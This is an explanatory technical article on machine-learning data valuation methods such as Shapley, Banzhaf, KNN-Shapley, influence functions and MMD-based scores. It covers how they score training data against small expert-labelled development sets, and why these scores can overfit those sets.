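# Valuing Training Data Against a Small Expert-Annotated Development Set, and the Risk of Overfitting It

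## What it means to value training data against a trusted development set

Data valuation is a family of machine-learning methods that score each training example by how much it helps or harms the resulting model. Computing this score, called the example's data value, requires a measure of model quality, usually the model's performance on a separate, smaller set of examples with trusted labels. Experts often make or check these labels. Because expert labels are expensive, there tend to be only a few hundred of them, compared with thousands or millions of training labels from a web search, a script or hurried annotators.

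In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) used a small trusted set to value noisy training images for a classifier of seven types of skin lesion. They searched Google Images for the name of each lesion and kept 165 pictures per type, 1,155 in all, expecting many to be mislabelled or irrelevant. They scored each picture by how much it helped a model classify 400 images from HAM10000, a collection that specialists had photographed and labelled. They then deleted the pictures with negative scores, weighted the rest by their scores, and retrained. Accuracy on another 400 HAM10000 images, not used until then, rose from 29.6% to 37.8%. That is still poor, though guessing among the seven types would give only about 14%.

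### Three data sets and their jobs

The web pictures in this case are the training set. The first 400 expert-labelled images are the development set, or dev set, which is used to score the training data. The second 400 are the test set, which is kept out of both training and valuation and used only to check the result. Most papers, including *Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set* (Jahagirdar, Wang and Jia, 2024), call the dev set a validation set, but Ghorbani and Zou call theirs a test set. Readers therefore need to check which set "test accuracy" refers to in a valuation paper.

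An older and more modest use of dev sets is to choose between models. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) used a rule-based program to label 224,316 chest X-rays from the radiologists' written reports. The program often returned "uncertain", and for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it did so almost twice as often as it returned "positive". Three radiologists labelled the 200 studies in the dev set by majority vote, and five labelled the 500 in the test set the same way. Irvin and colleagues used the dev set to choose among five ways of treating the uncertain labels, and among saved versions of each model.

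Data valuation uses the same sort of labels to make far more decisions. In the skin case, it used 400 expert labels to decide, one by one, whether to keep each of 1,155 training pictures. With so many decisions based on so few labels, some pictures may be kept because they happen to suit those particular 400 images. This is overfitting the dev set, which means choosing or weighting training data so that performance improves more on the dev set than on fresh data from the task.

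### The utility function

A valuation method needs a rule that gives every subset of the training data a number. Researchers call this rule the utility function and usually define it as

$$u_D(S) = \mathrm{perf}_D(A(S)).$$

Here $S$ is any subset of the training set $N$, $A$ is the learning algorithm that turns $S$ into a model, and $\mathrm{perf}_D$ measures how well that model does on the dev set $D$. In the skin case, $u_D(N)$ is the share of the 400 expert-labelled images that a model gets right after training on all 1,155 web pictures. Removing one training picture and retraining either leaves this share unchanged or changes it by a multiple of 0.25 percentage points, because each dev image is 1/400 of the dev set.

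The analyst has a good deal to decide before this formula can produce a value, including which examples go into $D$. Ghorbani and Zou balanced their set across the seven lesions, so improvement on a rare lesion counted as much as improvement on a common one. A dev set with the lesion proportions of a real clinic would have assigned high values to different images.

The labels in $D$ also depend on who made them and how. CheXpert's radiologists could mark a finding as present, likely, unlikely or absent, and Irvin and colleagues counted "likely" as present. The CheXpert test set has two kinds of expert label, one from radiologists who looked at the images and one from a radiologist who saw only the reports. The two do not always match, and *VisualCheXbert* (2021) is an attempt to resolve this discrepancy.

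The choice of performance measure is just as open. For a classifier that tells dogs from cats, the task doesn't determine which measure to use. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) lists several defensible choices, including accuracy, F1 (a score that combines the share of the model's positive calls that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds) and AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one).

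An example's value also depends on the learning algorithm, because an example that is important to a logistic regression may be unimportant to a neural network. Training also involves randomness, so the same subset can give a different utility on each run. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, consider defining utility as the average over many runs, which removes the problem in principle but multiplies an already large amount of computation.

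The utility $u_D$ is still a stand-in for the population utility $u_P(S)$, which Jahagirdar and colleagues define as the same model's performance over the whole population of cases the dev set is supposed to come from. Practitioners want the values under $u_P$ but cannot compute them, so they compute the values under $u_D$ and rely on the two being close. They may not be close because of sampling error, or because the experts' examples come from the wrong population, which more labels from the same source would not fix. The test images in the skin experiment guard only against sampling error, because they come from HAM10000, as the dev images do. The rise to 37.8% is therefore good evidence about HAM10000 but much weaker evidence about, say, photographs that patients take with their phones.

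### From marginal contributions to data values

The marginal contribution of an example $i$ to a subset $S$ that does not contain it is the change in utility from adding it:

$$\Delta_i(S) = u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S).$$

In a training set of $n$ examples, each example has $2^{n-1}$ marginal contributions, one for every subset of the others, and these can differ a lot. Adding a clear picture of a melanoma may greatly improve a model trained on ten images but do nothing for one trained on a thousand. The common data values average these contributions in different ways.

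The leave-one-out value uses only one of them, the contribution to all the other data at once:

$$\phi_i^{\text{loo}} = u(N) - u(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Leave-one-out valuation is easy to understand, but it can undervalue duplicated examples. If the training set holds two copies of an informative picture, removing either copy may not change the model's score on the development set, in which case both get a value of zero.

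The Shapley value brings in every subset. It averages the marginal contributions within each subset size and then averages across sizes:

$$\phi_i^{\text{shap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\},\,|S|=k}\Delta_i(S).$$

The Banzhaf value also covers every subset but ignores size and takes the plain average:

$$\phi_i^{\text{banz}} = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\Delta_i(S).$$

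All three are semivalues, meaning weighted averages of marginal contributions in which the weight depends only on the size of the subset. In general form,

$$\phi_i(u) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} w_k\,\bar\Delta_i(k), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k = 1,$$

where $\bar\Delta_i(k)$ is the average marginal contribution of $i$ to subsets of size $k$. The weights look like this, with the skin case as an example:

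| Value | Weight $w_k$ on size $k$ | With 1,155 training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 if $k = n-1$, otherwise 0 | Everything on the other 1,154 pictures together |
| Shapley | $1/n$ | The same weight on every size from 0 to 1,154 |
| Banzhaf | $\binom{n-1}{k}/2^{n-1}$ | Over 99% on sizes from 526 to 628 |

The Shapley value gives every subset size equal weight, including sizes for which the utility may be undefined. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, imagine an ordinary least-squares regression with 1,000 records and 100 variables. With fewer than 100 records, the regression has no unique solution, so the utility of those subsets is undefined, but they carry a tenth of the Shapley weight. The analyst might use a regularised regression for small subsets or give them all the utility of having no data. Both choices are reasonable,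 and they can lead to different values. Some software makes this choice without alerting the analyst. For example, the opendataval package ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default.

The standard argument for the Shapley value is that it alone has four properties. An example that adds the same amount to every subset gets that amount (zero, if it never changes anything). Two interchangeable examples get equal values. Values are linear in the utility. Finally, the values add up to the utility of the full training set, if the utility of no data is counted as zero, a property called efficiency. Leave-one-out also has the first three properties, as does every semivalue, so efficiency is what singles out Shapley. Ghorbani and Zou are therefore mistaken when they present the first three as enough to determine the Shapley value up to a constant and write that leave-one-out does not satisfy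 them. Wang and Jia, following earlier work by Kwon and Zou, argue that efficiency is not essential in machine learning, since utility is seldom money and many applications need only a ranking. For cleaning data, at least, this means the fairness argument gives little basis for choosing between Shapley and Banzhaf, and the choice has to depend on which one finds bad data more reliably.

Linearity deserves a closer look, because much of the later theory depends on it. In words: if one utility is a weighted sum of others, an example's value under it is the same weighted sum of its values under the others. Dev-set accuracy is such a sum. Let $u_v(S)$ be 1 if the model classifies dev example $v$ correctly after training on $S$, and 0 if it does not. Accuracy is the average of these over the $m$ dev examples, and so

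$$\phi_i(u_D) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{v \in D}\phi_i(u_v).$$

The score of a web picture in the skin case is therefore an average of 400 smaller scores, one for each expert-labelled image. Average loss can be split up in the same way as accuracy, but F1 can't, because it is a ratio. Each mistake in the experts' labels enters the value of every training picture with a weight of 1/400. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* that averaging also hides which dev examples a training example helps with. Two training examples with equal values may help on quite different dev examples, and taking the top scorers can then fill the selection with near-duplicates.

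### Where the methods came from

Leaving out one point at a time is an old idea in statistics. Cook's distance, from 1977, measures how much a linear regression changes when one point is left out. Retraining a large model once per example is too slow, so *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses gradients to estimate how the loss would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 for dividing a reward among the players of a cooperative game. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) credits two groups with applying it to training data in 2019: Ghorbani and Zou, who named their version Data Shapley, and Jia and colleagues, who went on to find a fast exact calculation for nearest-neighbour classifiers. In 2022, Wang and Jia adopted the Banzhaf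 value, which comes from the study of voting power, because its rankings are more stable when training is noisy.

### What people do with the scores, and what "harmful" means

The simplest use is finding wrong labels. A person checks the training examples in order of value, starting with the lowest, so only the ranking matters. Ghorbani and Zou tried this on three data sets with mislabelled examples, and the bad labels turned up early. Their dev sets were large relative to the training data, though. Each had 1,000 examples, as did two of the three training sets. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) searches 160,800 human preference judgements for labelling errors without using a trusted dev set. It flags a record when putting similar records from the same collection in a language model's prompt shifts the probability of that record's label unusually far, up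 or down.

Removing or reweighting data, as in the skin case, also needs a cut-off or a scale. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) lists pruning, reweighting and targeted buying of new data among the uses of data values for language models. Results for these uses are uneven. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the utility function, Shapley values can be no better than chance at identifying the better of two subsets, though they work well when the data mix clean and plainly bad examples.

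Efficiency matters when paying contributors because payment depends on the actual amounts, and the shares should add up to the whole. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) applies the Shapley value to this problem, with whole data sources instead of single examples as the players. Ghorbani and Zou were more cautious and did not propose paying people exactly the value calculated for their data.

In all of these uses, people call a training example harmful when its value falls below some cut-off, often zero. A harmful example can still have a correct label, because its value also depends on the dev set. Ghorbani and Zou valued a collection of face photographs, 21% of them of women, for a gender classifier, against a dev set balanced by sex and skin colour. Accuracy on 400 held-out photographs rose from 84.1% to 91.5%, and every photograph with a negative value was of a man. There is no reason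 to think those labels were wrong. The collection had too many men for that dev set, and many of the same photographs might have scored above zero against a dev set with the collection's own proportions.

Medical records from 22 British health centres gave a similar result. When Ghorbani and Zou valued each centre's data for predicting colon cancer, Nottingham's had a clearly negative value. Age is the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham the patients later diagnosed were not significantly older than the others, and Ghorbani and Zou suspect that this explains the score. The Nottingham records may still be accurate, and dropping them might improve a model for the general population but harm one for patients in Nottingham.

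## How the scores are calculated, and how a point comes to be marked harmful

Calculating Shapley or Banzhaf values directly from their formulas requires a trained model for every subset of the training data. The 1,155 web pictures in the skin case have more than $10^{347}$ subsets, so nobody calculates the values that way. Researchers may instead sample subsets, or replace the model with a simpler one whose values have an exact formula. They may also estimate each example's effect from the gradients of a single trained model, or compare the training data with the dev set directly, without using a model. The resulting scores differ in meaning and sometimes in sign, so a cut-off that works for one kind of score can be wrong for another.

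### Retraining on sampled subsets

Sampling usually starts from another way of writing the Shapley value. Put the training examples in a random order and add them one at a time, retraining after each addition. An example's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[u(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - u(P_i^\pi)\right],$$

where $P_i^\pi$ is the set of examples that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. A Monte Carlo estimate takes the average over a random sample of orders. It assumes nothing about the learning algorithm, but each order takes $n$ training runs.

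How many orders are enough? Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, cite a bound. To have all $n$ estimates within $\epsilon$ of the true values with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to sample

$$T = \frac{r^2}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

orders, where $r$ is the width of the range of marginal contributions. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) has the same expression without the $n$ for a single example. If the utility is accuracy, contributions lie between −1 and 1, so $r = 2$. In the skin case, an error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability would then take about 215,000 orders, or 248 million training runs. Even that would be too coarse. The values add up to no more than the full model's accuracy, so if this was about 30% on the dev set, the average value was under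 0.0003. The bound covers the worst case and real estimates converge faster, but it gives little practical guidance. Ghorbani and Zou simply sample until the averages settle.

Ghorbani and Zou also cut each order short, at a point that depends on the dev set's sampling error. They estimate this error by recalculating accuracy on random resamples of the set. Once a model trained on part of an order performs within this error of the full model, they count the contributions of all the remaining examples as zero. With 400 dev images and an accuracy near 30%, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, far more than one more training image usually adds. A smaller dev set has a larger error, so the calculation stops earlier and ignores more of what examples contribute to large training sets. In Ghorbani and Zou's tests on synthetic data, values from only the first quarter of each order had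 a rank correlation of about 0.8 with values from complete orders. That is probably good enough for finding the worst examples, but less so for deciding whether a middling example's value is positive or negative.

Gradient Shapley, a faster variant, passes through the data once, taking one gradient step per example, so processing a whole ordering of the data takes about as much computation as one short training run. Its values correlated with the slower method's at 0.86 on a breast-cancer prediction task, but at only 0.57 on flower photographs with some wrong labels.

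Randomness in training is another source of error. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia valued images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, five times with the same dev set, changing only the random seed used in training. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.04 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out. Knowing which images ranked worst in one run was almost no help in predicting which would rank worst in the next.

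The Banzhaf value allows more efficient sampling. Its estimator draws random subsets that include each training example with probability one half, and trains a model on each subset. The estimate for example $i$ is the average utility of the subsets that contain $i$ minus the average utility of those that don't. Every trained model contributes to every example's estimate, and the number of models needed for a given maximum error grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Wang and Jia show that no other semivalue in use has an efficient estimator of this kind. Estimating the Banzhaf value still takes many training runs, which is too slow for a large model.

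### An exact formula for nearest neighbours

A $K$-nearest-neighbour classifier has no training phase. It stores the training examples and labels a new case by a vote of the $K$ closest ones. Jia and colleagues' exact calculation of the scores for this classifier takes little more computation than sorting a list.

Take one dev example $v$ with label $y_v$, and number the training examples from nearest to farthest. The utility of a subset is the share of the $K$ votes that go to the right label. If there are at least $K$ training examples, the values follow from a recursion that begins with the farthest one:

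$$\phi_{(n)} = \frac{\mathbb{1}[y_{(n)} = y_v]}{n}, \qquad \phi_{(i)} = \phi_{(i+1)} + \frac{\mathbb{1}[y_{(i)} = y_v] - \mathbb{1}[y_{(i+1)} = y_v]}{\max(K, i)}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The recursion works because two examples next to each other in the sorted list are nearly interchangeable. If their labels match, they have the same value. If one label is right and the other wrong, swapping one example for the other changes a subset's utility only when the subset contains fewer than $K$ closer examples, and the change is then $1/K$. Averaging over all subsets gives the fraction in the formula. The farthest example matters only in subsets with fewer than $K$ other members, because only then is it counted in the vote.

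By linearity, a training example's final score is the average of its values over the dev examples. Computing the scores takes one sort of the training set per dev example, so the skin case would require sorting 1,155 pictures 400 times. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to 10 million training examples. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) describes unweighted nearest neighbours as the only commonly deployed model whose exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently. If closer neighbours get larger votes, the running time of Jia and colleagues' exact algorithm rises to the order of $n^K$.

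A small example shows how much can depend on one expert label. Let $K = 1$, and place three training examples on a line: A at 1 (plus), B at 2 (minus) and C at 4 (plus). The dev set has two examples, d1 at 0 and d2 at 2.4. The experts label d1 plus.

For d1 the order from near to far is A, B, C. C has the right label, so it starts with 1/3. B has the wrong label and gets $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$. A gets $-1/6 + 1 = 5/6$. B's score is −1/6 because adding B lowers accuracy on d1 in only one of the six orders in which the three examples can be added, when C comes first and B then replaces it as the nearest neighbour.

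For d2, the order is B, A, C. If the experts label d2 minus, only B is right, and it gets the whole value of 1. If they label it plus, C and A get 1/3 each and B gets $1/3 - 1 = -2/3$.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1, labelled plus | 5/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| d2, if labelled minus | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d2, if labelled plus | 1/3 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| Average, d2 minus | 5/12 | **5/12** | 1/6 |
| Average, d2 plus | 7/12 | **−5/12** | 1/3 |

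The same example, B, ties for the most valuable if d2 is a minus and is the only harmful one if d2 is a plus.

A training picture's score can depend heavily on the few dev images close to it, and on whether the experts labelled those few correctly, even though each of the 400 dev labels has a weight of only 1/400. The recursion implies that the $i$-th nearest training example to a dev example can gain or lose at most $1/\max(K,i)$ from it. With $K = 5$, this limit is 0.2 for the nearest picture and 0.002 for the 500th nearest.

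The larger assumption is that the nearest-neighbour classifier is a fair stand-in for the model someone wants to train. For images and text, people usually measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network produces in its last layers (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023, *Threshold KNN-Shapley*). This brings the stand-in closer to the real model, but the values may still differ. When Ghorbani and Zou valued the 22 British health centres for ten cancer-prediction tasks, the nearest-neighbour and logistic regression rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.32, and for one cancer the correlation was negative. The logistic regression and random forest rankings did not agree very well either, with a correlation of about 0.52, so the stand-in is only part of the problem.

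### Estimating influence from gradients

Influence functions keep the real model but train it only once. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, who apply them to human preference data, write the influence of example $i$ as

$$I(i) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(D;\theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta^*).$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the trained model's parameters, $L(D;\theta^*)$ for the loss on the dev set and $\ell_i$ for the loss on the training example. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

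The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ is the direction in parameter space in which the loss on example $i$ rises fastest. Multiplying it by $-H^{-1}$ gives the shift in the fitted parameters when the example gets a little more weight. Multiplying that shift by the dev-loss gradient gives the resulting change in dev loss.

A positive influence score means that giving the example more weight would raise the dev loss, so the example is harmful. Data values, such as Shapley values, have the opposite sign because they measure gains in performance. Deleting the examples with the lowest influence scores, as one would with Shapley values, therefore removes the most helpful ones.

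Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, fitted to the training values 1, 2 and 6 by minimising the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1. With one dev value of 2, the dev-loss gradient is $3 - 2 = 1$. The gradient for the training value 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, so its influence is $-(1)(-3) = 3$, and it counts as harmful. The training value 1 has an influence of −2, so it counts as helpful. If the dev value had been 4, every sign would flip and 6 would become the most helpful training value.

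The same example shows that the estimate is only first-order. Removing a training point changes its weight by $-1/n$, so the formula predicts that removing 6 will lower the dev loss by 1. The loss does fall, but only by 0.375, from 0.5 to 0.125. The error shrinks as $n$ grows, because each point then has less weight.

The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strongly convex, and that training has minimized it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients meets these conditions. Neural networks generally don't, so for them the formula is a heuristic that needs testing. Because the formula approximates leave-one-out, it also handles duplicates poorly.

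The Hessian is the main computational burden because it has a row and a column for every parameter. Min and colleagues tuned 42 million parameters of a language model, so the full matrix would have had about $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ entries. Their approximation, DataInf, replaces the inverse Hessian with dot products between gradients. They also compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which cuts storage for 15,000 training examples from about 2.4 terabytes to less than 4 gigabytes. After one training run, the method needs only one gradient per example, so it can handle models that would be impractical to retrain thousands of times.

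### Distance from a clean reference set

Other methods score training data without specifying a model or a performance measure. They treat the dev set as a sample of good data and give a training example a high score if it brings the training distribution closer to that sample. One such method, KAIROS (Zhu, Prashant and colleagues, 2025), is based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions calculated from the similarities between pairs of examples.

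For $m$ dev examples and $n$ training examples, the part of the score that concerns the features is

$$s_{\text{feat}}(i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{v \in D} k(x_v, x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} k(x_j, x_i),$$

where $k$ is a similarity that is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. An example scores high where dev data are common and training data are scarce.

This part ignores labels, so Zhu and colleagues add another. They train a classifier on the dev set, have it predict class probabilities for each training example, and measure how far the given label is from the prediction:

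$$s_{\text{label}}(i) = -\,\lVert \hat p(x_i) - e_{y_i} \rVert_2 .$$

The vector $e_{y_i}$ has a 1 in the position of the given label and 0 elsewhere. In a two-class problem where the classifier gives "melanoma" a probability of 90%, the label "melanoma" scores −0.14 and the other label −1.27. The final score is $(1-\lambda)s_{\text{feat}} + \lambda s_{\text{label}}$, with $\lambda = 0.03$ in the experiments. The label part needs its minus sign, because without it the least plausible labels would score highest. Zhu and colleagues derive the sign correctly but leave it out of their summary of the algorithm.

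The calculation compares every pair of training examples once, so the work grows with $n^2$, but it needs no retraining. When new data arrive, the old scores need only small updates. On 10,000 images arriving in 100 batches, KAIROS was 28 times as fast as recomputing KNN-Shapley after each batch.

An earlier method, LAVA, uses a different distance, the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to move one distribution onto the other. Zhu and colleagues object that LAVA drops a term from the derivative of this distance, and that the part it keeps does not have a unique value. In their comparison, LAVA's top 100 examples shared 60 with the true leave-one-out list, against 99 for KAIROS. "Leave-one-out" here means the change in the distance when an example is removed, not the change in a model's accuracy. The 99 therefore shows that KAIROS calculates its own quantity well,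 but not that this quantity tracks usefulness. Zhu and colleagues do prove that the gap between training and dev loss is at most a constant times the discrepancy, but the constant depends on the loss function and could be large.

Tests on corrupted data give more direct evidence. Zhu and colleagues typically used 10,000 training examples, corrupted 20% of them with noise or wrong labels, and kept 300 clean examples as the dev set. KAIROS was the best method at finding the corrupted examples in six of eight tests and the second best in the other two. Zhu and colleagues also varied the size of the dev set in a test on film reviews with randomly replaced words. LAVA needed 9,000 clean reviews before 77% of the reviews in its lowest-ranked fifth were corrupted, while KAIROS needed 30. The gap is large, but reviews with randomly replaced words are unlike normal text, and 30 examples may not be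 enough to catch the subtler errors that experts are meant to find.

The method assumes that the dev set has the right mix of cases. Many of the web pictures in the skin experiment were not taken through a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument used for HAM10000. A correctly labelled phone photograph of a melanoma would get a low feature score because it looks unlike the dev images, even if a model could learn something from it. The label part of the score also depends on the dev set, because its classifier is trained on only those 300 examples and its mistakes directly affect the scores.

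### Where to draw the line

Most of these methods rank the training examples, and someone then has to choose a cutoff for "harmful". The most common rule is to mark everything below zero (or above it, for influence functions), because removing an example with a negative contribution should help. However, the position of zero depends partly on conventions unrelated to the data.

One such convention is the utility of an empty training set. Jia and colleagues' formula sets it to 0. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) sets it to the accuracy of random guessing, because a classifier with no data can still guess. The paper also stops counting missing votes as wrong answers. In the example with A, B and C, random guessing is right half the time, and the correction lowers every value by 1/6. The ranking stays the same, but if d2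 is a minus, C falls from 1/6 to 0 and goes from mildly useful to borderline.

KAIROS has a similar difficulty. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a suitable similarity function, the feature score is positive where dev data are clearly denser than training data and negative where they are clearly sparser. They add that this separation may fail with finite samples. The combined score also includes a label part that is never above zero. Adding it can lower a score but never raise it, so zero no longer separates the denser regions from the sparser ones.

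Another rule is to mark a fixed fraction, such as the lowest 10%. It uses only the ranking of the scores, but it requires a good guess at how much of the data is bad. In the same note, Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in 13 data sets and compared this rule with one that does not use the error rate, which splits the scores into two clusters and marks everything below the lower cluster's centre. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, marking the lowest 10% gave an F1 of 0.86, while clustering gave 0.53 from the same scores. On CIFAR-10, both did badly, at 0.18 and 0.04. The fixed-fraction rule was set using the true error rate, which nobody knows in practice. Still, the choice of rule made far more difference on MNIST than the corrected formula made on any of the 13 data sets, where the largest gain was 0.034.

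The most cautious approach is to have people review the worst-ranked examples, so that they can keep the ones with correct labels, which are common. When Min and colleagues had people check 100 preference records flagged by their influence scores, the reviewers found 47 mislabelled. Automatic deletion would have removed the other 53 as well. Some of those may have harmed performance on that dev set, but a reviewer who looks only for wrong labels cannot tell.

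### Inflated values

Even if zero were the right boundary in theory, KNN-Shapley values tend to be too high. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) show this in *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value*, using SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. They sorted 10,000 training examples by value, divided them into 20 equal groups, and removed one group at a time. If removing a group improved the nearest-neighbour classifier, they counted that group as harmful.

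Deleting the 1,452 examples with negative values raised accuracy from 72.7% to 81.6%. Another 4,548 examples were in the harmful region despite having positive values, and deleting those as well raised accuracy to 89.8%. By this measure, 60% of the training set was harmful, and the zero cut-off identified less than a quarter of it.

Yang and colleagues attribute the positive values of harmful groups to very small subsets. An example with the right label gets full credit when it is added to an empty subset, where there is nothing to compare it with, and the farthest example can never have a negative value. The recursion starts from the farthest example's value and uses it to calculate the value of every closer example. Wang and Jia's correction for the empty set removes part of the problem. Over nine data sets, the average share of harmful groups with positive values was 56% with the original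 formula and 42% with the corrected one.

The proposed remedy, Calibrated KNN-Shapley, gives a value of zero to the $T$ training examples farthest from each dev example and starts the recursion at the next one in. The recommended setting is $T = n - 2K$, which leaves only the $2K$ nearest examples with a score. Yang and colleagues compared the results after deleting everything with a negative value, using $K = 10$:

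| Data set | Harmful groups missed, original | Harmful groups missed, calibrated | Accuracy with all data | After deletion, original | After deletion, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56% | 11% | 72.7% | 81.6% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49% | 9% | 59.6% | 64.6% | 71.6% |
| MNIST | 81% | 20% | 96.3% | 96.8% | 98.3% |
| Wind (weather data) | 39% | 0% | 87.0% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Average of all nine | 56% | 10% | 82.9% | 86.5% | 89.6% |

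Part of the gain from calibration comes from deleting more data, and part comes from ranking the examples better. When Yang and colleagues deleted the lowest-valued 30% under each method, average accuracy was 86.4% with the original values and 89.8% with the calibrated ones. The benefit mostly carried over to other classifiers. On the Wind data, deleting examples with negative calibrated values raised logistic regression's accuracy from 85.0% to 93.5%. On another data set, Pol, the accuracy of a support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes with the widest possible margin) fell from 96.5% to 96.0%, but deleting by the original values had lowered it to 86.5%.

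Yang and colleagues' explanation of their method is weaker than their results. Their recursion applies the ordinary KNN-Shapley calculation to each dev example's $2K$ nearest neighbours, and small subsets of those neighbours still count, although they describe the method as ignoring subsets with fewer than $T$ examples. Calibration moves value towards close neighbours without changing the total. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for choosing $T$ and recommend their setting because it worked best in their tests.

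The scores may also overfit the dev set. In these experiments the dev set was a tenth the size of the training set, and each dev example was used to score only 20 training examples, so a training example's value depended on two dev examples on average. On SST-2, Yang and colleagues used 1,000 dev labels to delete thousands of training examples, many of them probably on the evidence of one or two nearby sentences. They describe no separate test set, so some of the rise from 72.7% to 89.8% may come from a better fit to those 1,000 sentences.

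## Mathematical results on small development sets

When a typical score depends on about two dev examples, as in Yang and colleagues' tests, a new sample of dev examples would change many of the scores. Statistical theory gives the likely size of the change for a single score and shows why the problem gets worse when an analyst uses thousands of scores to choose data. As before, $m$ is the number of dev examples, although some papers use $k$ or $n_{\text{val}}$.

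### The error in one value

When the utility is accuracy or average loss, a training example's data value is the mean of its values on the individual dev examples. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, arrange these values in a matrix, with a row for each training example and a column for each dev example. The data value is the mean of a row. If the dev examples are independent draws from the population, the standard error of that mean is

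$$\mathrm{SE}(\phi_i) = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the entries in row $i$. The standard error is the typical distance between the value on this dev set and the value on the whole population. KNN-Shapley calculates every entry of the matrix anyway, so the standard errors cost almost nothing extra.

In the example with A, B and C, where the experts label d2 minus, B's row has the entries −1/6 and 1. B's value is 0.42, with a standard error of 0.58, so two dev examples are too few to tell whether B is helpful or harmful.

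Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many expert labels. The formula assumes that the examples are independent, which is often untrue of medical data. Four hundred photographs of 100 patients hold less information than one photograph each of 400 patients, so the formula would underestimate the error for the smaller group of patients. It also leaves out mistakes the experts make consistently.

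Methods that sample subsets add Monte Carlo error to the error from the dev set. More training runs reduce the Monte Carlo error, as a bound in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) confirms, but not the error from the dev set. An analyst with a large computing budget and 200 dev examples can therefore end up with very precise estimates that are still wrong because the dev set is small.

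The formula doesn't work for F1 or AUROC. F1 has no per-example values to average. AUROC is an average over pairs of one positive and one negative example, and these pairs overlap. A dev set with 10 positives and 190 negatives has 1,900 pairs, but each contains one of the same 10 positives, so dividing by $\sqrt{1900}$ would make the value look far more certain than it is. For both measures, the analyst can instead resample the dev set many times and recalculate the values. This needs no retraining if the software has saved every model's predictions on the dev set.

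### A general bound, and how large a typical value is

Jahagirdar and colleagues prove that the expected error of a Shapley value, compared with its value under the population utility, is at most of order $1/\sqrt{m}$. They assume utilities have a bounded range and the dev set is a random sample from the population. They also assume that the training data come from the same population, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

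The proof starts with one fixed subset $S$. The model trained on $S$ doesn't depend on the dev set, so its dev-set performance differs from its population performance only by sampling error of order $1/\sqrt{m}$. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such utilities, so its error is at most the sum of their errors. The Shapley value averages these contributions, so its expected error is at most the largest expected error among them. The same argument applies to every semivalue.

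When utility is measured as accuracy on $m$ development examples, each utility has an expected error of at most $1/(2\sqrt{m})$, so the expected error of a data value is at most $1/\sqrt{m}$. With 200 development examples, this bound is about 0.07.

Data values are usually far smaller than this bound. If 1,000 training points together raise accuracy by 0.3, their Shapley values add up to 0.3, so the average value is 0.0003, less than 1/200 of the bound.

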